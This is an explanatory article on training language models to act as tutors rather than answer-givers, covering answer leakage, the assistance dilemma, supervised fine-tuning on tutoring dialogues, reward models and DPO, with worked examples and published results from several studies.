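# Training Language Models to Tutor: Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Behavior

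## Why language models give answers, and how they can be retrained to teach

Pedagogical alignment means training a language model to behave like a good tutor instead of an answering assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train these models further to be helpful, which for most users means giving the answer. Students doing homework are an exception, because the answer is often the least valuable part of the exercise. Since about 2023, researchers at universities and at companies including Google have tried to change this behavior with further training. They have worked mostly on school mathematics, where a computer can check whether the student's final answer is correct.

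A jacket costs 80 francs after a 20% discount, and a student has to find the original price. The student adds 20% of 80, which is 16, to the sale price and answers 96 francs. The correct answer is 100 francs, because the shop took 20% off the original price.

A tutor can tell the student the answer: "Not quite. 80 francs is 80% of the original price, so divide 80 by 0.8 and you get 100." A tutor can guide the student with a question: "Suppose the jacket did cost 96 francs. What would it cost after 20% off?" The student works out 76.80, sees that this isn't 80, and has a reason to doubt the method as well as the number. Or a tutor can withhold help: "Not quite. What is the next step?" This gives nothing away, but a student who thinks adding 16 was the right step is stuck.

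The guiding reply is an example of scaffolding, which is temporary help, such as a hint or a smaller question, that lets a student take the next step alone. Teaching mainly through such questions is called Socratic tutoring. The telling reply is an example of answer leakage, which means giving the solution or so much of it that little remains to work out. Researchers differ on how much a tutor can reveal before it counts as telling. For example, the question "80 francs is 80% of the price, so what is 80 divided by 0.8?" leaves the student only one division. *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) counts a reply as telling only if it states the final answer before the student has reached it, so this question would pass. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) also fails a tutor who makes the remaining work trivial, so this question would probably fail.

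### Why the answer comes first

The usual explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. Much of that text has a question followed by an answer, and very little shows a teacher waiting while a student works out the answer. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google's early tutoring model LearnLM-Tutor, describes high-quality teaching as effectively absent from this text.

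In the second stage, people compare replies and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Raters typically judge one turn of a conversation at a time. They will reasonably prefer the reply to the jacket question that gives 100, because a guiding question helps only after the student has answered it, which the rater doesn't see. Jurenka and colleagues add that models tend to agree with the user, so a student who pushes can get the model to stop tutoring. Students also push a model harder than they would a human teacher, because the social norms that keep them patient with a person are weak in a chat window.

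In 2023, Macina and colleagues had expert annotators rate ChatGPT as a tutor, and it revealed the solution 66% of the time. A year later, Jurenka and colleagues warned that models were improving so quickly that such complaints might be out of date by publication. But in October 2026, Macina and colleagues still described the same default behavior and gave the same two causes, the training text and the ratings. This explanation is an argument from how training works, and it doesn't establish how much each cause contributes.

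### How much help is too much

Teachers faced this problem long before chatbots. Koedinger and Aleven, who studied tutoring software, named it the assistance dilemma in 2007, as Macina and colleagues recount. A student who gets too little help struggles, but one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor has done the work. Giving students information helps them work quickly and accurately, while withholding it forces them to generate a solution and draw on what they already know.

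Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, give the standard argument for withholding answers. They sort what students visibly do with learning material into four modes. A passive student only receives the material. An active student handles it, by underlining or copying out a step. A constructive student produces something that the material did not contain, and an interactive student does so in dialogue with someone else. They predict that learning increases from passive to interactive. In the jacket example, reading the reply that gives the answer is passive, copying down "80 ÷ 0.8" is active, and writing "I took the percentage of the wrong price" is constructive.

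Later papers often reduce this to the claim that students remember more of what they produce than of what they read. Chi and Wylie make a broader claim about depth of understanding. They support it with laboratory and classroom studies of note taking, concept mapping and self-explanation, but concede that a student who looks passive may be thinking hard.

Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) make a serious case for the other side, arguing that experts often thrive without much guidance while nearly everyone else does better with full, explicit instruction. They attribute this to working memory, which can hold very little new information but almost unlimited familiar information that long-term memory has already organized. In the jacket problem, a good guiding question can fail if the student doesn't grasp that a percentage is always a percentage of something. The student may take the same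 16 francs off 96, arrive at 80, and conclude that 96 was right. A short explanation with a worked example would probably teach that student better.

Explaining an idea is still different from doing the whole task for someone. VanLehn et al. (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children gained most with tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child the entire assembly and asked the child to repeat it, and Wood and Middleton called the result "disastrous". Assembling a puzzle is very different from learning percentages, so the study doesn't settle the argument. LearnLab's reference entry *Assistance dilemma* seems right that no level of help is best in general, because the best level depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. This makes training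 a model harder, since the tutor has to infer what the student knows from a few typed sentences.

### From instructions to training

The easiest remedy, and the most popular, was a system instruction, text that a developer or teacher places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Jurenka and colleagues cite a count in which 25 of 33 papers at a 2023 workshop on generative AI for education relied on such prompts. When they tried prompting themselves, it worked for some things, such as asking for the student's grade level and choosing words to suit, but not for most of teaching. Someone has to write down what a good tutor does, when, and with which exceptions, and nobody has that list. The results were also inconsistent, because an instruction can only partly change the behavior a model learned in earlier training. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu,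 Macina and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls prompting tedious and sensitive to changes.

That conclusion comes from older models, and it was too broad even for them. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested models first with a brief request to respond as a caring, experienced teacher and then with a detailed set of tutoring rules. With the rules, replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini outscored those of human teachers in 82% of cases, up from 50%. A small Llama model from Meta barely changed, going from 64% to 63%. Even with the rules, GPT-4o-mini dropped to 70% in longer conversations. A prompt can therefore greatly improve how some models tutor, and the better argument for training is that a school needs the model to behave this way every time.

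Training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects dialogues with good tutor replies and trains the model to imitate those replies. If the jacket dialogue is included, training raises the probability of each word of "Suppose the jacket did cost 96 francs", given the conversation and the words before it. Because these are someone else's conversations, the model doesn't learn how its own replies would affect the student.

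Other methods learn from comparisons, in which someone marks one of two replies as better, such as a reply that guides the student over one that gives the answer. A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores a reply or a whole dialogue. In reinforcement learning (RL), the tutor model then produces its own replies, and training adjusts it toward those with a higher score, called the reward. When people supply the comparisons, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same procedure that made assistants so quick to give answers. Preference optimization also trains on pairs, but its usual form, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model.

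In principle, a developer could keep RLHF and change what the raters prefer, but Jurenka and colleagues explain why this is hard. Raters disagree even about ordinary replies, and in teaching, several moves may be equally good. It is also unclear whether to ask teachers or learners, or how to combine their preferences if they differ.

RL can instead reward a complete conversation, which suits tutoring better because an early question may not help the student until several turns later. This takes a very large number of conversations, so researchers use language models in place of human students and raters. A simulated student plays the learner, and the developer prompts a model judge to rate or accept each dialogue against written criteria, such as whether the tutor gave the answer away. Both cost little and can run continuously, but the tutor may learn what works on one particular simulated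 student and judge, while real students may respond to something else.

### Measuring a tutor

The most direct measure is the solve rate, the share of sampled attempts in which the student model gets the right answer. Its gain is the rate after tutoring minus the rate before. If a student model solves the jacket problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and in 12 of 16 afterwards, the rate rises from 25% to 75%, a gain of 50 percentage points. But a student model that retries the problem with the conversation still in view can copy the 100 from the telling reply. Researchers therefore also report a leakage rate, the share of conversations in which the tutor gives the solution away, usually as judged by a model. A low leakage rate does not prove good teaching, since the tutor that only asks for the next step never gives the solution away.

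Macina and colleagues measured that tutor while building MathDial, a set of 2,861 tutoring dialogues that much later work reuses. They sampled 50 ChatGPT solutions to each of their grade-school word problems and kept the most common wrong answer as the student's mistake. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, then played a student who had made that mistake. One of 91 people with teaching experience tutored this simulated student, with the correct solution in hand, and had to choose a type of move before writing each reply. Focus moves direct the student to a step of the problem, Probing moves explore the idea behind it, Telling moves reveal part of the strategy or the answer, and Generic moves include greetings and other general conversation.

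Focus made up 37% of the teachers' replies. Telling was the rarest move, but it became more common as conversations went on and students got stuck on some part of the problem. The teachers judged that they had cleared up the mistake in almost 89% of conversations, in about 75% mainly by scaffolding and in about 14% by revealing most of the answer. They handled the assistance dilemma by asking first and telling when the questions stopped working. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the teachers may have treated a machine differently from a child.

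The same team then had three automatic tutors work with the simulated student and compared these conversations with the human ones. The first tutor only repeated "What is the next step?", the second was ChatGPT with a prompt, and the third was Flan-T5, a small Google model that the team had fine-tuned on MathDial.

| Tutor | Student right within 5 turns | Tutor told within 5 turns | Student right within 10 turns | Tutor told within 10 turns |
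|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 30% | under 1% | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers | 59% | under 1% | 82% | 4% |

Repeating the same question for five more turns helped no students. ChatGPT's students did much better with the extra turns, but ChatGPT also gave away the answer twice as often, so some of that success may come from copying. The human teachers' results matter most because they show that a tutor can do well on both measures, at least when the tutor has the solution and the student is simulated. The teachers got 82% of students to the right answer while telling it to only 4%.

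Such conversations are slow to run and depend on the student model. Macina and colleagues built MathTutorBench as a quicker test. Its seven tasks fall into three groups. Two test the mathematics by having the model solve a problem or break it down into guiding questions. Three test whether the model understands the student, by having it judge whether a solution is correct, find the first wrong step, or reach the right answer despite a mistake in the conversation. The last two ask for the tutor's next reply, one under the brief request and the other under the detailed rules, and both also have a harder set of longer dialogues.

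A tutor's next reply has no single correct version to compare it with, so the team trained a reward model to score it. Later papers call this model Ped-RM. It began as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and learned from 8,136 pairs of replies. MathDial supplied 3,615 of them. In these the preferred reply is a Focus or Probing move from one of the teacher's first three turns, and the rejected one comes from the written solution. The other 4,521 pairs come from MRBench, a collection of tutor replies that human annotators had marked on eight criteria, including whether the reply locates the mistake, reveals the answer or gives the student something to act on. There the preferred reply is the one that meets more criteria. For a conversation x with a better reply y₁ and a worse reply y₂, training reduces the quantity

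loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )

where r is the score, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that may be zero. With no margin, a better reply that scores two points above the worse one gives a loss of about 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way.

The team tested Ped-RM on 482 replies by novice tutors from a separate dataset called Bridge, each paired with an expert teacher's revision. Ped-RM scored the expert's version higher in 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models used as judges preferred the expert's version in under 70% of pairs, even with detailed criteria in their prompts. General reward models that rank ordinary chat replies well did only slightly better than guessing. This fits the explanation of why assistants give answers, since a score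 that reflects the quality of chat replies hardly reflects the quality of teaching. Papers report either the Ped-RM score or a win rate, which is the share of a model's replies that score above the human teacher's reply at the same point.

The score may not be fully reliable. In one example that Macina and colleagues publish, a question about a student's correct step scores almost as high as a question about the mistake. The student correctly works out that 24 people with two sandwiches each need 48 sandwiches, then wrongly assumes two croissants per sandwich and doubles the number. A reply that praises the wrong answer scores −5.09, and the human teacher's reply, which gives away part of the calculation, scores −1.91. Asking how many croissants each sandwich requires, which addresses the mistake, scores 7.66, while asking why the student multiplied 24 by 2, which was the correct step, scores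 7.47.

This evidence suggests that Ped-RM rewards the form of a probing question much more than its aim. This may be partly because of the training pairs. MathDial's Focus category includes "So what should you do next?", which is almost the same as the reply that left the student stuck at 96 francs, and such replies count as the better ones in the MathDial pairs. Ped-RM also scores a reply before the student responds, so the score cannot reflect whether the student then made progress.

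## SocraticLM and other models fine-tuned on tutoring dialogues

Training a tutor by imitation takes many good dialogues, which are hard to get. MathDial needed 91 people to produce 2,861 dialogues. For *SocraticLM*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead had language models write 35,151 dialogues about school mathematics, roughly twelve times as many, and trained a small model on them.

### How three model agents wrote the dialogues

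Liu and colleagues started with 11,147 primary-school word problems and a short list of guiding questions for each. In one problem, Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and she wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. The guiding questions ask how many pages she read today, how many she has read in total, how many are left, and how many she should read tomorrow. The lists keep the teaching style consistent, which matters because a model that learns many teachers' methods at once may mix them up.

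Three agents, each a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a different prompt, then acted out each lesson. The teacher agent opened with the first guiding question and had to lead the student through the list. The student agent replied as a primary-school pupil. The teacher could explain a concept directly if the student was struggling with it. Otherwise it couldn't state the answer, even as a rhetorical question, and it had to respond to mistakes with questions that hinted at them. The dean agent read each of the teacher's replies before the student saw it and rewrote any that broke the rules.

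In the published example, the student says that Julie read 12 pages today. The teacher asks what 12 times 2 is. The dean rejects this question because it gives the student the calculation and doesn't address the mistake. The new version reminds the student that Julie read twice as many pages today and asks how many that would be.

At each turn, the student agent picks one of six situations and answers accordingly: the student misunderstands the problem, misunderstands the teacher, calculates badly, lacks the necessary knowledge, has little interest in learning, or is strong in every respect. Because GPT-4 made the choice itself, the mix is uneven, with mostly strong students or ones who have trouble with calculation or knowledge.

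To fill the gaps, Liu and colleagues added 22,000 exchanges, each with one student message and one reply. The student gives a wrong answer in 10,000 of them. Another 6,000 contain a student's question, 4,000 contain a correct answer in different words, and 2,000 contain an off-topic remark, such as a question about the weather.

### Training and testing SocraticLM

The team fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6b, an open model with six billion parameters. For each reply it had to imitate, the model received the conversation so far, the problem, the answer and a worked solution. The team left out the guiding questions because the model might have learned to copy them. A final round of training on ordinary problem-solving data kept the model from losing its ability to do mathematics.

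For the main test, ten annotators compared SocraticLM's next reply with GPT-4's in 1,000 conversations, without knowing which was which. The score is

score = ½ × (1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons)

so a model that is level with GPT-4 gets 0.50. SocraticLM got 0.62, which means that its wins exceeded its losses by 24% of all comparisons. Four narrower tests used 100 exchanges each and measured how often a model responded properly.

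| Test | ChatGLM3-6b before training | GPT-4 | SocraticLM without the single exchanges | SocraticLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Recognizes a wrong answer | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Recognizes a correct answer | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Explains well when asked | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Declines an off-topic question | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

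When trained on the full dialogues alone, without the single exchanges, the model scored slightly above GPT-4 overall but recognized only 27% of wrong answers. It had learned the style of a Socratic teacher but not to check what the student said, probably because the simulated student was right so often that the teacher's reply was usually to move on to the next question.

When Liu and colleagues removed only the exchanges with correct answers, the model developed the opposite fault. It tended to treat any answer as wrong, and its recognition of correct answers fell from 98% to 58%. Adding data didn't necessarily help either. The model needed about 26,000 full dialogues to overtake GPT-4, but it got worse at spotting mistakes when the team increased the original number of dialogues by 25% without adding wrong-answer exchanges. A model trained by imitation learns how often its examples do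 something as well as how they do it, so the mix of examples matters at least as much as the number.

SocraticLM beat GPT-4, the much larger model that wrote its training replies. GPT-4 wrote those replies with guiding questions to work from and a dean to correct them, and fine-tuning made this supervised behavior the smaller model's default. That is a real achievement, but the size of the win is less certain. The test conversations came from the same pipeline as the training data, and the annotators were told to favor replies that ask a question and withhold the answer. No students took part, and each test covered a single reply. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues later measured how often SocraticLM leaks answers over a whole conversation.

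Some of SocraticLM's questions also do little for the student. In one sample, a student knows to divide 35 cookies among 5 people but gets 8 each. GPT-4 states that the answer is 7. SocraticLM suggests double-checking and asks what 35 divided by 5 is, which avoids giving the answer but only repeats the question the student just got wrong.

### Synthetic dialogues with a teaching plan

SocraticLM used guiding questions only to shape its training data. The finished tutor in *SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026), which helps beginners fix faulty Python programs, follows a plan during the lesson. The plan lists three to eight items that the student should understand or repair. At each turn, the tutor classifies the student's message, for example as incorrect or confused, marks which items the student has now demonstrated, and writes a reply. The lesson ends only when the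 student has demonstrated every item and the program passes its tests, so a student who fixes the bug by luck still has to show that they understand it.

The training data is much smaller than SocraticLM's, with 1,213 dialogues about 419 programs. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both tutor and student, and another model checked the messages. To avoid the bias toward strong students, Kopytskyi and colleagues chose the type of each student message at random, using fixed probabilities. A "persistent" student is wrong in 35% of turns and a "receptive" one in 20%.

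One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model, and compared it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in conversations with simulated students about 53 new programs. The fine-tuned tutor gave the solution away too early in 13% of conversations, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. Its conversations took about eight rounds, compared with five for GPT-4o. A model judge rated the fine-tuned tutor's questions higher, but rated the tutor lower on technical correctness and on how well it responded to the student's latest message.

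The fine-tuned model's bigger weakness was planning. Only 11 of the 53 plans it wrote were technically valid, so the comparison with GPT-4o used plans that GPT-4o had written and another model had checked. After fine-tuning, the small model was much better at questioning a student about a bug than at identifying the bug.

### Dialogues from human teachers

A synthetic teacher knows only as much about teaching as its prompt and its underlying model supply. Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026), in *ConvoLearn*, brought back human teachers and kept the simulated student. They began with a theory called knowledge building, in which students learn by proposing ideas, criticizing them and improving them together. They divided it into six dimensions:

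- cognitive engagement, or how deeply the student thinks
- formative assessment, which means checking understanding during the lesson
- accountability to evidence and reasoning
- cultural responsiveness
- metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking
- power dynamics, which includes whether the student's own ideas drive the conversation

The team split these further into 21 skills and assigned each teacher two of them. Teachers who passed a quiz on their skills held six conversations about Earth science with "Jamie", a seventh-grader played by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 323 teachers finished. The website counted keystrokes to catch anyone pasting in a chatbot's text. The team removed suspect, incomplete and unsafe conversations, which left 2,134. Teachers and a language model rated these, and in the first version of the paper 1,250 met the team's quality standards.

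Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the dialogues that raters liked best. In the first version of the study, 31 teachers gave its conversations an average rating of 4.10 out of 5. Mistral-7B without fine-tuning got 2.59, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 2.87, although both had examples in their prompts. But the settings limited every reply to 45 tokens, or roughly 35 words. Large models usually write far more, so the limit may have cut Claude off in mid-explanation. In the revised version, which used different prompts for the comparison models, the average ratings were much closer, between 3.49 and 3.82. The fine-tuned model's large lead in the first version therefore seems to have come mostly from how the team set up the comparison.

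*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used real students as well as real tutors. Perczel and Chow work at Polygence, which pairs students with mentors from research universities for projects that typically last four to six months. The company had more than 100,000 hours of tutoring sessions. Another model cleaned the transcripts by correcting the grammar, deleting interjections such as "yeah", and removing the tutors' personal stories. Removing the stories protects the tutors' privacy, but it also removes part of how they teach, since building a relationship with the student takes up to a quarter of the first session.

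The team also fine-tuned a second model on the students' side of the transcripts, to use as a simulated student in tests. A model that was only prompted to act like a student imitated real students poorly. Real students talking to GPT-4 wrote about 26 words per turn and 10.5% of all the words in the conversation, while the prompted model wrote 66 words per turn and 22% of the total. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to the real students, which matters for any project that trains or tests a tutor on simulated students.

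Perczel and colleagues then compared human tutors with unmodified commercial models on six measures.

| Measure | Human tutors | Most unmodified models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains a question | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Share of the student's known background that the tutor uncovers | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
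| Asks about coding experience before a coding project | almost always | 50–80% |

Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the transcripts moved both toward the human figures on all six measures. The student's share of the words doubled, and conversations became about 50% longer. The models quickly learned to take shorter turns and ask fewer questions, but they took much longer to learn to ask about a student's background, and they still missed a lot of it. None of the measures shows whether the student learned anything or whether the tutor gave answers away. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all of them by following simple rules in a prompt.

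No common test covers these models, so it isn't possible to say which source of data is best. Each model changed most clearly in the behavior its data emphasized. Early solutions were not allowed in SocraticRepair's training data, and the model gave fewer of them. The tutors in TeachLM's data spoke briefly, and the models trained on that data also gave brief replies. Even a small dataset that contains no tutoring can have this effect. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 600 examples from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the paper's sample conversation, the tutor tells the learner, "You are assuming a lot of things".

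Models that imitate human tutors therefore also imitate their habits, including talking more than the student and giving away answers. Polygence's tutors did about 70% of the talking. In one ConvoLearn dialogue, Jamie asks what happens to the half of the Sun's energy that never reaches the ground. The teacher draws out comparisons with sunscreen and a sponge, then tells Jamie that 30% is reflected and 20% is absorbed. Sharma and colleagues present this dialogue as a good example of using familiar analogies. MathDial's teachers also sometimes gave away most of the answer.

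Telling a student the answer is sometimes the right choice, as the assistance dilemma suggests, but SFT doesn't teach the model why. Sharma and colleagues concede that this kind of training "teaches patterns, not purpose". SFT raises the probability of replies that tell the student the answer in exactly the same way as replies that guide. A developer who deletes every reply that tells also deletes the examples of when a student needs to be told.

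### When the tutor has to live with its own mistakes

Even if the dialogues were perfect, SFT would only train the model to continue conversations that someone else wrote, but with a student it has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones.

SocraticLM's training data probably contains few examples of a tutor retracting its own mistake, because the dean corrected the teacher's replies before the student saw them. A tutor would need to do this if it wrongly accepted 96 francs as the original price of the jacket, and the student then found that 20% off 96 is 76.80 and asked what went wrong. A model can learn less about recovering from mistakes when developers clean its training dialogues more carefully.

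Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, also use a mathematics tutor to illustrate this, and they work out how much damage such errors can do. Take a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, in which the tutor can earn or lose at most R points per turn. Let εᵢ measure how far the model's reply at turn i tends to differ from the original tutor's, given the original conversation up to that point. The gap between the two tutors' expected totals is then at most

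R × [ H·ε₀ + (H − 1)·ε₁ + … + 1·ε_(H−1) ]

An early error has the largest weight because it can affect every later turn. If ε is the same at every turn, the sum in brackets is ε × H(H + 1)/2, which is 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the possible damage. This is a worst case, and the tutor may well recover if the student points out the mistake.

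There is some evidence that models drift in practice, though it comes from programming. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compares software agents with the expert model they imitate. The gap between them narrowed slightly until about turn 10, grew sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing. If tutors behave similarly, the risk is small in SocraticLM's dialogues, which average five rounds, and much larger in hour-long sessions like Polygence's. SocraticLM's tests couldn't have detected drift, because GPT-4 wrote every conversation up to the reply being tested.

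The standard remedy, DAgger, dates from 2011. The model acts on its own, an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the developer adds these corrections to the training data and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues note that DAgger's worst-case error grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) applies the same idea to systems that carry out tasks through conversation, with users correcting the system's mistakes.

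Doing this for a tutor would require students to talk to it and teachers to rewrite its replies after every round of training. A stronger model could replace the teachers, but *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) warns that such a model's corrections can become unreliable in conversations that the weaker model produced entirely on its own. Judging a reply usually takes less work than writing a better one, which is a practical reason to let the tutor write its own replies and train it on ratings of their quality.

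## Preference training: choosing the tutor reply most likely to help the student's next step

Unlike imitation, preference training also teaches a model to avoid worse replies, but a person or another model has to judge which of two replies is better. Google used human judges for LearnLM, while university teams have mostly used models. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) based this judgment partly on a prediction of how the student would respond.

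### Building the pairs

Scarlatos and colleagues took conversations from MathDial and collected four possible tutor replies to each student message. The human teacher wrote one. GPT-4o wrote another from a prompt that described a good reply and asked for one that would lead the student to a correct response. Two Llama models, with eight and three billion parameters, wrote the others from a generic instruction to act as a math tutor. The smaller Llama model was useful mainly because it wrote bad replies, which gave DPO a clear contrast with the better ones.

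Each reply then received two scores. The first came from LLMKT, a language model from the team's earlier work that predicts whether the student's next message will be correct. From the conversation, including the new tutor reply, LLMKT estimates how well the student has mastered each skill that the tutor's question requires, then combines these estimates into a probability. Given one moment when a MathDial student went on to answer correctly and one when the student didn't, LLMKT assigns the first a higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

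The second score came from GPT-4o, which judged whether the reply was accurate, helped the student progress, identified the mistake, offered a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. It then gave an overall score from 1 to 10, which the team rescaled to between 0 and 1. The combined score is

s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

where y is the predicted probability of a correct response, r is the rescaled rubric score, and λ sets the weight of y. The team normally set λ to 0.5. Two replies became a training pair only if their combined scores differed by more than 0.1, because smaller differences are probably noise.

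In the jacket example, the student has just answered 96 francs. Suppose three possible replies get these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Tutor reply | y | r | s with λ = 0.5 | s with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose the jacket did cost 96 francs. What would it cost after 20% off?" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "80 francs is 80% of the price, so what is 80 divided by 0.8?" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
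| "Not quite. What is the next step?" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With λ at 0.5, both specific questions score higher than the vague one, which gives two pairs. The specific questions differ by only 0.05, so they don't form a third pair. With λ at 1, the rubric no longer matters, and the question that leaves the student only a division ranks first. LLMKT gives a high score to any question that the student will probably answer correctly, and a tutor can easily produce such questions by solving most of the problem first.

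### The DPO loss

Scarlatos and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,080 of GPT-4o's replies. They kept a frozen copy of the result as a reference model and then trained the tutor with DPO on 9,662 pairs. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

- x is everything the tutor receives before it replies: the instruction, the problem and the conversation so far.
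- w is the preferred reply and l is the rejected one.
- π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole reply w after reading x, and π₀(w|x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as in the loss for Ped-RM.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

The logarithms are natural, and training reduces the average loss over all pairs. The formula closely resembles the one for Ped-RM, in which a separate model scores each reply. DPO doesn't need a reward model because its score is β × log(π/π₀), which measures how much more likely the tutor has become to give that reply.

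The pair in which the tutor should prefer the 96-franc question to "What is the next step?" shows how the loss changes. At the start, the tutor and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then makes the 96-franc question twice as likely as under the reference model and the vague question a quarter as likely, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.25, or 2.08. With β at 0.1, σ(0.208) is 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.59.

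With β at 0.5, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.30. To reach the same loss with β at 0.1, the preferred reply's relative advantage would have to grow from a factor of 8 to about 33,000. A low β therefore lets training move the tutor further from the reference model. Modest changes to each word's probability can produce a factor that large, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its words. Scarlatos and colleagues used 0.1 because predicted student success didn't improve enough otherwise.

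The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of one reply changes relative to the other. If the 96-franc question became half as likely and the vague question a sixteenth as likely, the loss would still be 0.59, even though the tutor would have become less likely to give either reply.

### Predicted success and rubric quality

The team tested the tutors on 3,101 turns from 588 other MathDial conversations.

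| Tutor | Predicted student success | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the criteria | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama fine-tuned on human replies | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Imitating GPT-4o accounts for most of the improvement in the rubric score. DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement in predicted success, which GPT-4o barely improved even when prompted to do so. But LLMKT was used both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, so the rise in predicted success to 0.65 shows mainly that the tutor learned to write replies that score highly on LLMKT. GPT-4o likewise supplied the rubric scores for both training and testing.

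In one published example, a student is calculating Chloe's profit on strawberries that she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 a half dozen, but forgets to subtract what she paid. The human teacher points this out and tells the student to try again, a reply with a predicted success of 0.33. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total profit (0.59). The DPO tutor suggests first finding what Chloe paid for half a dozen, then asks "how much is $50 divided by 2?" (0.84).

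The DPO tutor breaks the problem into a manageable step, which can be good scaffolding, but it also chooses the calculation, as a tutor does by asking for 80 divided by 0.8. GPT-4o gave the DPO tutor's reply 10 out of 10 on the rubric, which covers only whether the tutor withheld the final answer. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tutor's questions require only simple arithmetic, but consider most more demanding. In one, the tutor asks how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB per minute, so the student has to decide what to do with the numbers.

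The team also trained versions with five values of λ. Giving predicted success more weight generally raised it and lowered the rubric score, but increasing the weight from 0.75 to 1 did not raise predicted success further. The rubric score was worse when predicted success had no weight than when it had a weight of 0.25. The two goals therefore overlap to some extent, perhaps because a question that the student can answer also tends to be clear.

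Two university students then compared the human, GPT-4o and DPO replies at 50 points in ten conversations, without knowing the source of each reply. On average they rated the DPO tutor best, both on the rubric and on how likely each reply was to produce a correct response. But they hardly agreed about which reply would work best. The correlation between their rankings was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and their average correlation with LLMKT was 0.08. LLMKT's 76% doesn't show that it can tell which reply would work best, because a model can reach that score by recognizing strong students and easy questions. Building pairs is harder because it requires predicting how the same student would respond to four different replies.

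### Preference training compared with imitation

Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) compared preference methods with SFT in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 played both student and tutor in conversations about college biology. The tutor labeled each reply with its assessment of the student's message, the action it was taking (such as giving a hint or the solution), and its progress through the problem's smaller questions.

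Sonkar and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on 600 of these conversations. They then compared the fine-tuned model's reply with GPT-4's at each point in 600 more. If any label differed, GPT-4's reply became the preferred one and the fine-tuned model's the rejected one. The pairs therefore target mistakes the model makes, but the method assumes that GPT-4 is right whenever the two disagree.

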